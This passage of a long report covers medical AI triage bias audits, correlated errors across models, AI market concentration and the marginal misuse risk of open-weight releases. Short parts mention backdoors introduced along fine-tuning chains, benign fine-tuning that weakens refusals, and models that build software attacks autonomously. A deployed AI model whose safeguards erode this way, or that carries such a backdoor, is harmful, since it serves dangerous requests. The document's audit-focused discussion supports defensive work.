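| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | Medical | 40.5 | 29.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 52.8 | 19.7 |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | Medical | 71.7 | 54.9 |

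Training for the exact task reduced the changes to about a quarter of the base model's rate. General medical training had no consistent effect, and the two larger medical models did far worse than the small general one. A model could look stable by ignoring everything added to a case, so Aljohani and colleagues also added details that should matter. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned Qwen rated the case more urgent every time, and the base model did so 86 per cent of the time.

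A model can change its rating for reasons other than discrimination. The base model changed its rating in 19 per cent of cases when told that the child was Black and in 16 per cent when told that the child was White, so most of the effect came simply from adding text. The family's language made a clearer difference. The model raised the urgency in 17 per cent of cases when the family needed an interpreter and in 5 per cent when they spoke English.

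Other researchers also need to confirm the fine-tuned model's lead. Aljohani and colleagues trained it themselves, partly on 245 cases in the style of the triage handbook, and their second test set also consists of 245 handbook-style cases, so the two sets may overlap. The model did well on the hospital cases too, but it learned from nurses' ratings, and earlier studies had found that such ratings differ by patients' race, language and insurance.

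Other comparisons give conflicting results, sometimes for the same family of models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to a medical question changed 20.3 per cent of answers across six models. OpenBioLLM was the least stable and MedGemma the most stable, though both are medical models. In *Large Language Models for Cancer Communication* (2025), the medical model MedAlpaca had the best score for gender bias, but general models were more consistent across racial groups. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) used several methods to fine-tune general image models to read X-rays. Accuracy improved, but fairness problems persisted.

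The choice of training data probably explains part of this variation. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) reports that adapting models with different medical datasets produces different amounts of stereotyping. Kale and Bajwa tested two medical models made from the same general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 432 X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Lingshu detected 67 per cent of the cases, while HuatuoGPT-Vision and the base model detected none. HuatuoGPT-Vision's overall accuracy was slightly higher than the base model's, so a buyer who looked only at the average would have missed the failure. Such a failure harms patients of every background, but it does more harm to groups in which the condition is more common.

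The label "medical" or "specialised" is therefore a poor guide to fairness, and a buyer has to test the particular version it will use. Many published audits can't help with this because they examine closed models through an API that does not identify a fixed version. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that this is true of most audits in medicine. A hospital can download most of the models in the triage study and run the same test on its own cases.

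Changing one detail at a time can miss bias, however. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied never received a patient's race, so switching the race in a patient's file would not have changed any score. An auditor using this test would have found no bias, even though the system passed over thousands of sick Black patients. To detect that a system is predicting the wrong thing, the auditor still needs to know what happened to the people it scored.

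## Checking whether separate models share the same flaws

An employer that distrusts its screening tool can run rejected applicants through a second one, and a hospital can have two models read each X-ray. The second model helps only if it gets some cases right that the first gets wrong. Using many models therefore protects people from errors only to the extent that the models fail on different cases. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for situations where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on similar ones.

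### How separate models come to share flaws

Two products may be built on the same base model. In Kale and Bajwa's X-ray test, HuatuoGPT-Vision missed the same collapsed lungs as its base model, so a hospital that used one to check the other would still have missed them. But Lingshu, which is built on the same base model, found most of them. A shared base model is therefore a reason to test for a shared flaw, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

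Models with different origins may have learned from the same data. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained simple models to make different predictions about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate records from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases. However, the models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, though not in every run. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss people whom every model fails.

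The same researchers expected a shared base model to increase shared failures too, but their results were mixed. Image models adapted from CLIP, a general model, had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs. Training a small classifier on top of an unchanged base produced more shared failures than fine-tuning the base itself.

A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, but there is less evidence about this route. *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data gradually lost the variety of the original. These experiments don't show how many particular errors pass from one model to the next. A model trained this way doesn't always inherit its teacher's faults. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 lacked much of R1's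 censorship.

### Tracing ancestry and counting joint failures

An auditor can start by tracing where each model came from. The download page of an open model usually lists its base model, and the auditor can compare the two sets of weights to confirm it. The intermediate versions matter too, because Casper and colleagues point out that a long chain of modifications gives more people the chance to introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors. For a closed model, the auditor has to ask the vendor.

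Shared wrong answers sometimes suggest that two models are related, even when nobody has announced it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The next step is to run the same test cases through every tool and record which tools fail on each case. Overall error rates are not enough, because two tools that each fail 10 per cent of the time may fail on the same people or on entirely different ones.

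The auditor can then compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the errors were independent. Suppose two screening tools each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, both will reject 1 per cent of suitable applicants (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors overlap heavily, both might reject 6 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 suitable applicants.

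| Outcome | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools reject | 10 | 60 |
| Only one tool rejects | 180 | 80 |
| Neither tool rejects | 810 | 860 |

Six times as many people have no second chance, although neither tool has become less accurate. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measure the overlap by the ratio

H = (share of people whom all the tools fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

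where f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k tools. A ratio of 1 is what independent errors would produce, and here it is 6. The highest possible value depends on the failure rates. Two identical tools that each fail 10 per cent of people have a ratio of 10, but two identical tools that each fail half of them have a ratio of only 2. An auditor should therefore publish the failure rates beside the ratio.

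The calculation requires a large test. If three tools each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail together in one case in 1,000 on average, so a test of 100 cases would probably contain no joint failures. The calculation also requires knowing which applicants were suitable. An employer that doesn't know this can still compare the tools' rejections, but two tools may reject the same applicant because both are right.

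### Shared errors across language models

Kim and colleagues compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

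On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and about 8 points higher when they had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company, architecture and size. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less protection against shared errors than they expect.

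To study the possible effect on job applicants, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these rejections may have been correct because the CVs were a poor fit for the job.

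Shared errors can also mislead auditors who use one language model to grade another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. Several audits of on-device models relied on automated graders, which is a reason to have people check a sample of the grades.

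Running several copies of one model adds very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model traded forecasts on 50 questions. The errors of two copies had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The number of independent forecasters that N such copies are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

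where ρ is the correlation. For ten copies this gives about 1.4. The ten-copy market was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

### How much of the overlap comes from hard cases

Models may fail together because some cases are hard for any model. Suppose that a fifth of suitable applicants have unusual careers, and that each of the two screening tools independently rejects 42 per cent of them and 2 per cent of everyone else. Each tool rejects 10 per cent of suitable applicants overall, but about 3.6 per cent are rejected by both, more than three times the 1 per cent expected from multiplying the two overall rates.

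An applicant rejected by both tools is equally badly off whatever the cause, but the employer's remedy depends on the cause. Buying a tool with another base model may not help people with unusual careers, while sending their applications to a human recruiter might.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, taking question difficulty into account. It used a method from the same family as CAISI's ability scores, in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the model and the question. Much of the apparent overlap disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

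This correction can also hide real overlap. It infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a set of hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated. The similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models. On the larger leaderboard, which consists mostly of open-weight models, they found two clusters that matched the models' makers and families better than they matched subject matter or accuracy, and concluded that some of the overlap there is real.

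An auditor should therefore include models of varied origin, calculate the expected number of joint failures with and without adjusting for difficulty, and report whether the conclusion changes. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) offers some reassurance about the size of the problem. Across 50 language models and six prediction tasks, the models resembled one another, but people were rarely excluded by all of them and left with no recourse. Rewording the prompt also changed a single model's predictions somewhat.

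### What monoculture does to employers and applicants

A shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use either its own recruiters' ranking or an algorithm's more accurate ranking, which is the same for both.

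Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that hire in turn from the same candidates, each using either its own recruiters or a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiters would instead give it a fresh judgement of everyone still available. Under the paper's assumptions, this fresh judgement is worth more when the recruiters and the algorithm are equally accurate. A somewhat more accurate algorithm makes up for the loss, so each firm chooses it. But each firm then faces a competitor that is better at taking the strongest candidate first. The paper showed that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though they would hire better people if neither did.

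The proof shows that such a loss can occur, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related model of hiring and finds no serious risk to overall welfare.

Records of real applications give stronger evidence of repeated rejection. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics' models compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average, so independent decisions would have produced a figure of roughly 3 per cent (0.42⁴). A more exact comparison, using each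 position's own rejection rate, also found more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce, however many positions people applied for. Part of the excess may come from who applies repeatedly, since people who find a job stop applying.

To find out whether applicants could avoid repeated rejection by applying more widely, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But when jobs were drawn at random from those that similar applicants had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

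By contrast, Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, which used a mixture of screening methods, and found that repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. Shared models may not fully explain the difference, because pymetrics let people take its games only once every 330 days. One poor result could therefore count against someone in every application screened by pymetrics for most of a year. The researchers also had no measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes.

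Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared algorithm need not leave more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates by working down a shared ranking, ten people remain jobless, the same number as if each firm had its own ranking, though perhaps not the same ten people. Kim and colleagues' simulations partly support this. When the number of jobs was fixed and all firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, but firms hired fewer of the people whom human raters had scored highest.

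The objection holds for jobs, where someone else fills the vacancy, but not for medical diagnosis, where no other patient benefits if two models miss the same collapsed lung.

### Fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident

Products made from the same base model may inherit its defects but lose its safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety training, and Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released.

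A likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to improve the model's answers to the new examples. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on thousands of helpful replies to medical questions, none of those examples trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can therefore change the weights behind its refusals without lowering its score on the examples, and the clinic's accuracy test will not detect the weakened refusals.

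The clinic can check this by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the replies one by one, as it would for a compressed copy. It should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because the model may also have started refusing too much. The size of the change probably depends on the model, the data and the amount of training, so one company's good result is weak evidence about another's product.

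### Repairs reach only those who adopt them

A company that hosts a model can repair it for all its users at once. The developer of an open base model can only publish corrected weights and, as Tse and colleagues point out, nothing obliges anyone to adopt them. To get the correction, a firm that has fine-tuned the old version usually has to fine-tune the new one, test it again and persuade its customers to install it.

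The losses compound along the chain. Suppose that 70 per cent of the firms that fine-tune the model adopt a repair, 70 per cent of the product makers they supply do the same, and 70 per cent of those makers' customers install the update. The repair then reaches only 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, of customers. Old versions do stay in use, and Gemma 2 was still popular in SentinelLABS's survey. One advantage of slow uptake is that faulty updates also spread slowly.

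A shared base also saves work. If fifty products use the same model, one team can find a flaw and warn all fifty makers, who can then start from the same corrected version. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when many interacting algorithms produce them.

In the pymetrics study, for example, researchers could examine positions at 156 employers without approaching each one, because a single vendor held the records. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended Black applicants at about 90 per cent of the rate for White applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But of the 772 individual positions with enough data, 82 failed the rule for Black applicants. Since pymetrics ran the models itself, it could have replaced the ones responsible without waiting for its customers to install anything.

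## Measuring whether control of AI has become less concentrated

Pymetrics could correct its models centrally, and the same control gave it influence over hiring at 156 employers. A count of employers would make this market look dispersed, even though they all used one vendor. Whether AI as a whole has become less concentrated also depends on what is counted. The answer differs for chips, cloud hosting, base models, applications and revenue, and it also depends on whether developers are grouped by company or by country.

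### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, so a score of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal-sized companies. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

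Suppose that 100 applications each have 1 per cent of a market. The index is 100 × 1², or 100, which suggests strong competition. But if 70 of them use one base model and 30 use another, the index for base models is 70² + 30², or 5,800, which is more concentrated than a market split equally between two companies. If both model developers buy all their chips from one supplier, the index for chips is 10,000.

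The index does not show whether a company is large because it shut out its rivals or because it made a better product. It also does not show how easily customers could leave. The developer of a downloadable model has less power over its users than the developer of a closed model with the same share, because users can keep their copies and run them elsewhere.

### Chips, cloud hosting and models

Akimitsu calculated the index for successive layers of the AI supply chain. The table uses those figures except for the accelerator score, which is a minimum calculated from the leading firm's share alone.

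| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | One firm, 86% | at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter | Top developer, 19% | 1,149 |

Akimitsu does not name the accelerator firm, but only Nvidia has such a position. Its chips depend on suppliers with even larger market shares. Publishing a model's weights leaves these layers as concentrated as before, because a company that hosts Kimi K3 needs much the same hardware as one that trains a closed model.

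The cloud figure measures revenue from cloud infrastructure of all kinds, so it only roughly indicates who controls the computing power used for AI.

The model figure is the least reliable. It comes from a single day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives a higher score for the market in access to language models, where the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The paper calls the latest score "moderately concentrated", but that score is above the current American threshold for high concentration.

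OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. In the week ending 22 November, two DeepSeek models handled about 80 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Their combined share of 38 per cent adds more than 1,400 to the index, which exceeds the index's total for the whole market in July.

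Market shares also don't show the ties between companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map supply, investment, ownership and other links among about 9,700 organisations. Such a map can show circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. The HHI would count all three as independent. The map leaves out private deals, and it is most complete around large model developers because the search began with 36 of them.

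### What downloads show

Hugging Face's download counts are the main public record of how widely people adopt open models. Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded in February 2026, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Qwen had more downloads than all the other tracked developers combined.

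Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests a model's files, and some programs do this automatically during testing. But a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, reduced the first problem by using Hugging Face's internal records. They counted no more than one download per user per day and, for their main comparisons, excluded models more than a year old. Models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The share for models from companies of all kinds fell from about 70 to 37 per cent, while the share for models from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

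This dispersal was real, but it began to reverse in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14 per cent of downloads of recent models, and the concentration index rose for models, developers and countries.

The result also depends on who gets credit for an adapted model. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to run on laptops, accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Crediting a compressed copy of Qwen to the repackager instead of Alibaba makes the market look more dispersed. Repackagers have some power, since they influence which models ordinary users can run, but Alibaba chose the training data. The decline of the three American companies appears even when Longpre and colleagues credit each adapted model to the developer of its base model.

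One widely repeated statistic exaggerates how concentrated downloads are. Hugging Face (2026) stated that 200 models account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) repeats the claim. In Longpre and colleagues' study, 2,875 models account for that share, each of which was among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks.

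Many adapted models share a base, as in the invented example of 100 applications. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and Alibaba's models have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. Some derivatives become commercial products. According to Interconnects, the Composer model in Cursor, an American programming tool, was fine-tuned from a large Chinese model. A customer choosing between those two models would see two suppliers, although one model is built on the other.

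### What usage and spending show

Open-weight models handled 31 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. These figures imply that a token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open-weight model.

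Counting tokens overstates how much work open models do. An agent sends the same instructions and files back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user. By November, agents accounted for 79 per cent of tokens but only 54 per cent of spending. Measuring spending instead understates the work open models do, because a company that charges more for the same work appears to have a larger share.

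OpenRouter also accounts for just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they are probably more willing than most to try open ones. Yicai Global points out that the data excludes chatbots, developers' own APIs, other cloud platforms and local deployment. Open models' share of all use could therefore be far from 78 per cent.

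Even so, open models have gained revenue as well as volume, at least among OpenRouter's customers. Nagle and Yue found that open models accounted for about 20 per cent of the platform's tokens and 4 per cent of its revenue between May and September 2025. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through the platform and DeepSeek's brought in $76,000. A little over a year later, open models received more than a quarter of spending on the platform.

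This change is easy to miss because the older figures are still in circulation. Mozilla, the non-profit-owned maker of Firefox, reports in *State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models have about a third of usage and 4 per cent of revenue. The usage figure matches the one for late 2025 in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz. The revenue figure matches Nagle and Yue's for mid-2025. Mozilla therefore seems to have combined figures from two periods, and neither figure describes OpenRouter at the end of 2026.

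Use of open models is itself concentrated. Aubakirova and colleagues described a "pluralistic mix" in late 2025, when no single open model had more than about 25 per cent of open-model tokens. But one developer can have several popular models, and over the following year DeepSeek's models together accounted for 46 per cent of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the OpenRouter study. Squaring that share gives 2,116, so this part of the market exceeds the American threshold even without counting other developers.

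### Do open models disperse power?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2024 that openness does little to change who holds power. They say talk of open models obscures how few companies control the computing and infrastructure needed to build and run them. A start-up with free weights still has to buy or rent chips from the same suppliers.

The figures for chips support this argument, but the argument can obscure the substantial benefit of lower prices. Any company with enough hardware can host an open model if the licence allows it. In late 2025 OpenRouter's customers could choose among 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones on average and scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of graduate-level science.

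They also estimated how much money customers could save by switching to open models. They took cases where people used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks, then recalculated spending as if those people had switched. Average prices fell by more than 70 per cent. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, this would save $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions about the size of the market and the choice of replacement gave savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

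These are potential savings. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more existing users of open models would have paid for closed ones, and got only $350 million to $1.23 billion. Their larger estimate extrapolates from a platform with less than 1 per cent of the market and assumes that benchmarks and price capture what customers need. It also leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that companies build whole systems around a closed model, so moving to an open one may be expensive at first even if it saves money later.

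Some companies have switched to open models. According to Carey, the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73 per cent after doing so. But in the survey for Mozilla's report, although 79 per cent of developers used open models, only 51 per cent had put them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. The gap between open and closed models was wider in large companies, at 57 per cent against 73 per cent. Developers who had given up on open models most often cited integration, maintenance and operational complexity. Switching from one host of an open model to another should be easier than switching from a closed model to an open one, because the model stays the same.

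Being able to switch could also help customers who stay. A bank that could move its work to an open model can negotiate with a closed laboratory from a stronger position. List prices show little evidence of this effect so far, although private discounts would not appear in public data. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models stayed fairly steady in mid-2025. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell by 84 per cent between January and November 2026. 凤凰网科技 reports that customers moving to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28 per cent of this fall, and the reuse of stored input for 33 per cent. New models launching at lower prices accounted for only about 3 per cent. Most of the benefit from open models therefore seems to have gone to customers who switched.

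Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects open models to be the only practical way for most countries to begin building their own AI. Governments and public institutions can adapt an existing open model to local languages and laws, and keep it running if the developer withdraws its service. Some governments also fund new models, as Switzerland did with Apertus. South Korea has chosen five organisations to build competitive national models, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once in February 2026.

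National models reduce dependence on foreign developers but may increase demand for foreign chips. Open models could eventually weaken Nvidia's position, because hosts can adapt them to other hardware. Hugging Face reports growing support for chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and Chinese developers now release models that run on Chinese chips. Nvidia's share of the accelerator market suggests that these alternatives have had little effect so far.

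Widder and colleagues' argument is therefore persuasive about chips but weaker about models. Users of open models can now choose between hosts and have some protection against losing access, even though hardware suppliers have lost very little control.

### From American to Chinese developers

American organisations had over 60 per cent of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022. In the year to August 2025, China had 17.1 per cent of downloads of new models and the United States 15.8 per cent, according to Longpre and colleagues. Hugging Face puts China's share at 41 per cent for the past year. The figures probably differ mainly because Longpre and colleagues put individuals and international online groups in separate categories, although many of them adapt Chinese models.

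Chinese developers have replaced American ones as the dominant source of open models on OpenRouter. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers are Chinese, and together their models accounted for 83 per cent of open-weight tokens over the year to November 2026. If developers are grouped by country, these seven alone contribute 6,889 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up squared percentage shares.

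The number of models released also shows that many companies can compete while two states retain control. Akimitsu's index for developers of frontier models was about 490 in 2025, as if about 20 organisations had each released the same number of models. But Chinese organisations released 79 of the year's 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of at least 4,000 by country.

For countries other than the United States and China, the rise of Chinese developers adds an alternative to American suppliers. The Chinese government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas an American laboratory or the US government can cut off access to a closed model. But the Open Source Initiative points out that when a developer withholds its data and code, its design decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on the model. The censorship that auditors found in several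 Chinese models is one example.

Users also depend on the developer for the next version. Interconnects reports that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western ones in late 2025, although Meta no longer updated or supported them. People could keep using their copies, but those who wanted a better open model had to turn to another developer, and the best open models available were Chinese.

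### Licences and the cost of running large models

A licence can restore some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Large hosting companies need a separate agreement to offer Kimi K3, so Moonshot AI can influence which of them compete to host it and on what terms. A permissive licence doesn't give the developer this power. Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative.

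Many people who download models may not know what rights they have to use them. In Longpre and colleagues' data, 31 per cent of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented licence. Models that require users to accept conditions or share information before downloading accounted for another 3.6 per cent, up from almost none in 2022.

Cost excludes far more people from running the largest models. Chips with enough memory just to hold Kimi K3's compressed weights would cost about $700,000, at the price per gigabyte that Solaiman and colleagues estimated for running Llama 3.1 405B.

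The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but a few very large models pull up that average. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million parameters, and a model of that size would fit easily on a phone.

The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, so people who rely on a host for the largest open models may be able to switch if theirs raises prices or shuts down. The new host will probably still run the same weights on Nvidia's chips.

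## Estimating how much misuse an open release would add

Anyone who can move an open model to another host or run it at home, including a criminal, is free of its developer's control. But criminals also use search engines and closed chatbots, so showing that someone could misuse a model isn't enough to judge its release. An assessor has to estimate the release's marginal risk, the harm that would happen with it but not without it.

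*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step procedure for estimating how much misuse an open release would add. The steps would apply to scam emails as follows.

1. Name the threat. Criminals might use the model to write emails that trick a company's staff into paying false invoices.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails themselves or with a closed chatbot.
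3. List the existing defences. Email providers filter out many scams, and a company can require two people to approve each payment.
4. Estimate the added risk. The model might let criminals send more emails, or more convincing ones, for the same money.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond. Requiring two approvals helps however well the scammer writes, so companies can contain much of this threat.
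6. State the uncertainty and the assumptions. The estimate might assume, for example, that scammers can afford the hardware.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse against these steps. They found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. The studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps.

The added risk is a difference between two amounts of harm. Suppose criminals make N attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success does damage d. The expected harm is N × p × d, and the marginal risk of a release is

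N₁p₁d₁ − N₀p₀d₀

where 1 stands for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it. If 1,000 scams a year succeed 2 per cent of the time and each success costs $50,000, the harm is $1 million. If a release raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the harm becomes $2.25 million, so the release adds $1.25 million. Testing a model can help to estimate p₁. It reveals very little about N₁, which depends on how many criminals want to use the model and what it costs them.

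### Small additions that accumulate

The existing risk is hard to estimate when strong open models come out every few weeks, because each one becomes part of the risk against which assessors judge the next. Bengio and colleagues object that each release may then look harmless compared with the last while the total risk keeps growing.

Between mid-June and early November 2026, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each became the strongest open-weight model on at least one measure. If each release had added 5 per cent to the expected harm from misuse, the total would have risen by about 22 per cent (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22) in under five months, although each increase might have seemed acceptable on its own. Fifteen such releases would more than double the expected harm.

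A moving baseline also gives developers a reason to wait. If two companies have equally capable models, whichever releases its model first adds nearly all the risk. The other can then accurately report a marginal risk close to zero.

An assessor can reduce the problem by reporting the increase over a fixed reference point, such as the open models of January 2025, as well as over the best model now available. The comparison with current models is the right one for a decision about one release, because withholding a model cannot undo earlier releases. A government considering limits on open releases in general needs to know how much the total has risen since the fixed date.

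The baseline also depends on which closed models people can use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. In July AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested matched closed models from the previous November to February, before the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June, in a newsletter on the legal-policy site Lawfare, that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. By the end of September, however, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. An assessment made in June would therefore have needed a new baseline within three months.

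### Calculating the capability lag

Assessors often use the capability lag as a rough guide to marginal risk. If the lag is short, a new open model offers nearly the abilities of the best closed models without the safeguards around them. To calculate the lag on day t, an analyst takes the best score of any open-weight model available that day, S(t), and finds T(S(t)), the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high. The lag is

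L(t) = t − T(S(t))

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so a lag measured on the day of a release will be shorter than an average over several months.

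The lag also varies between releases. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one general index. AISI uses its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index for cybersecurity alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

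| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
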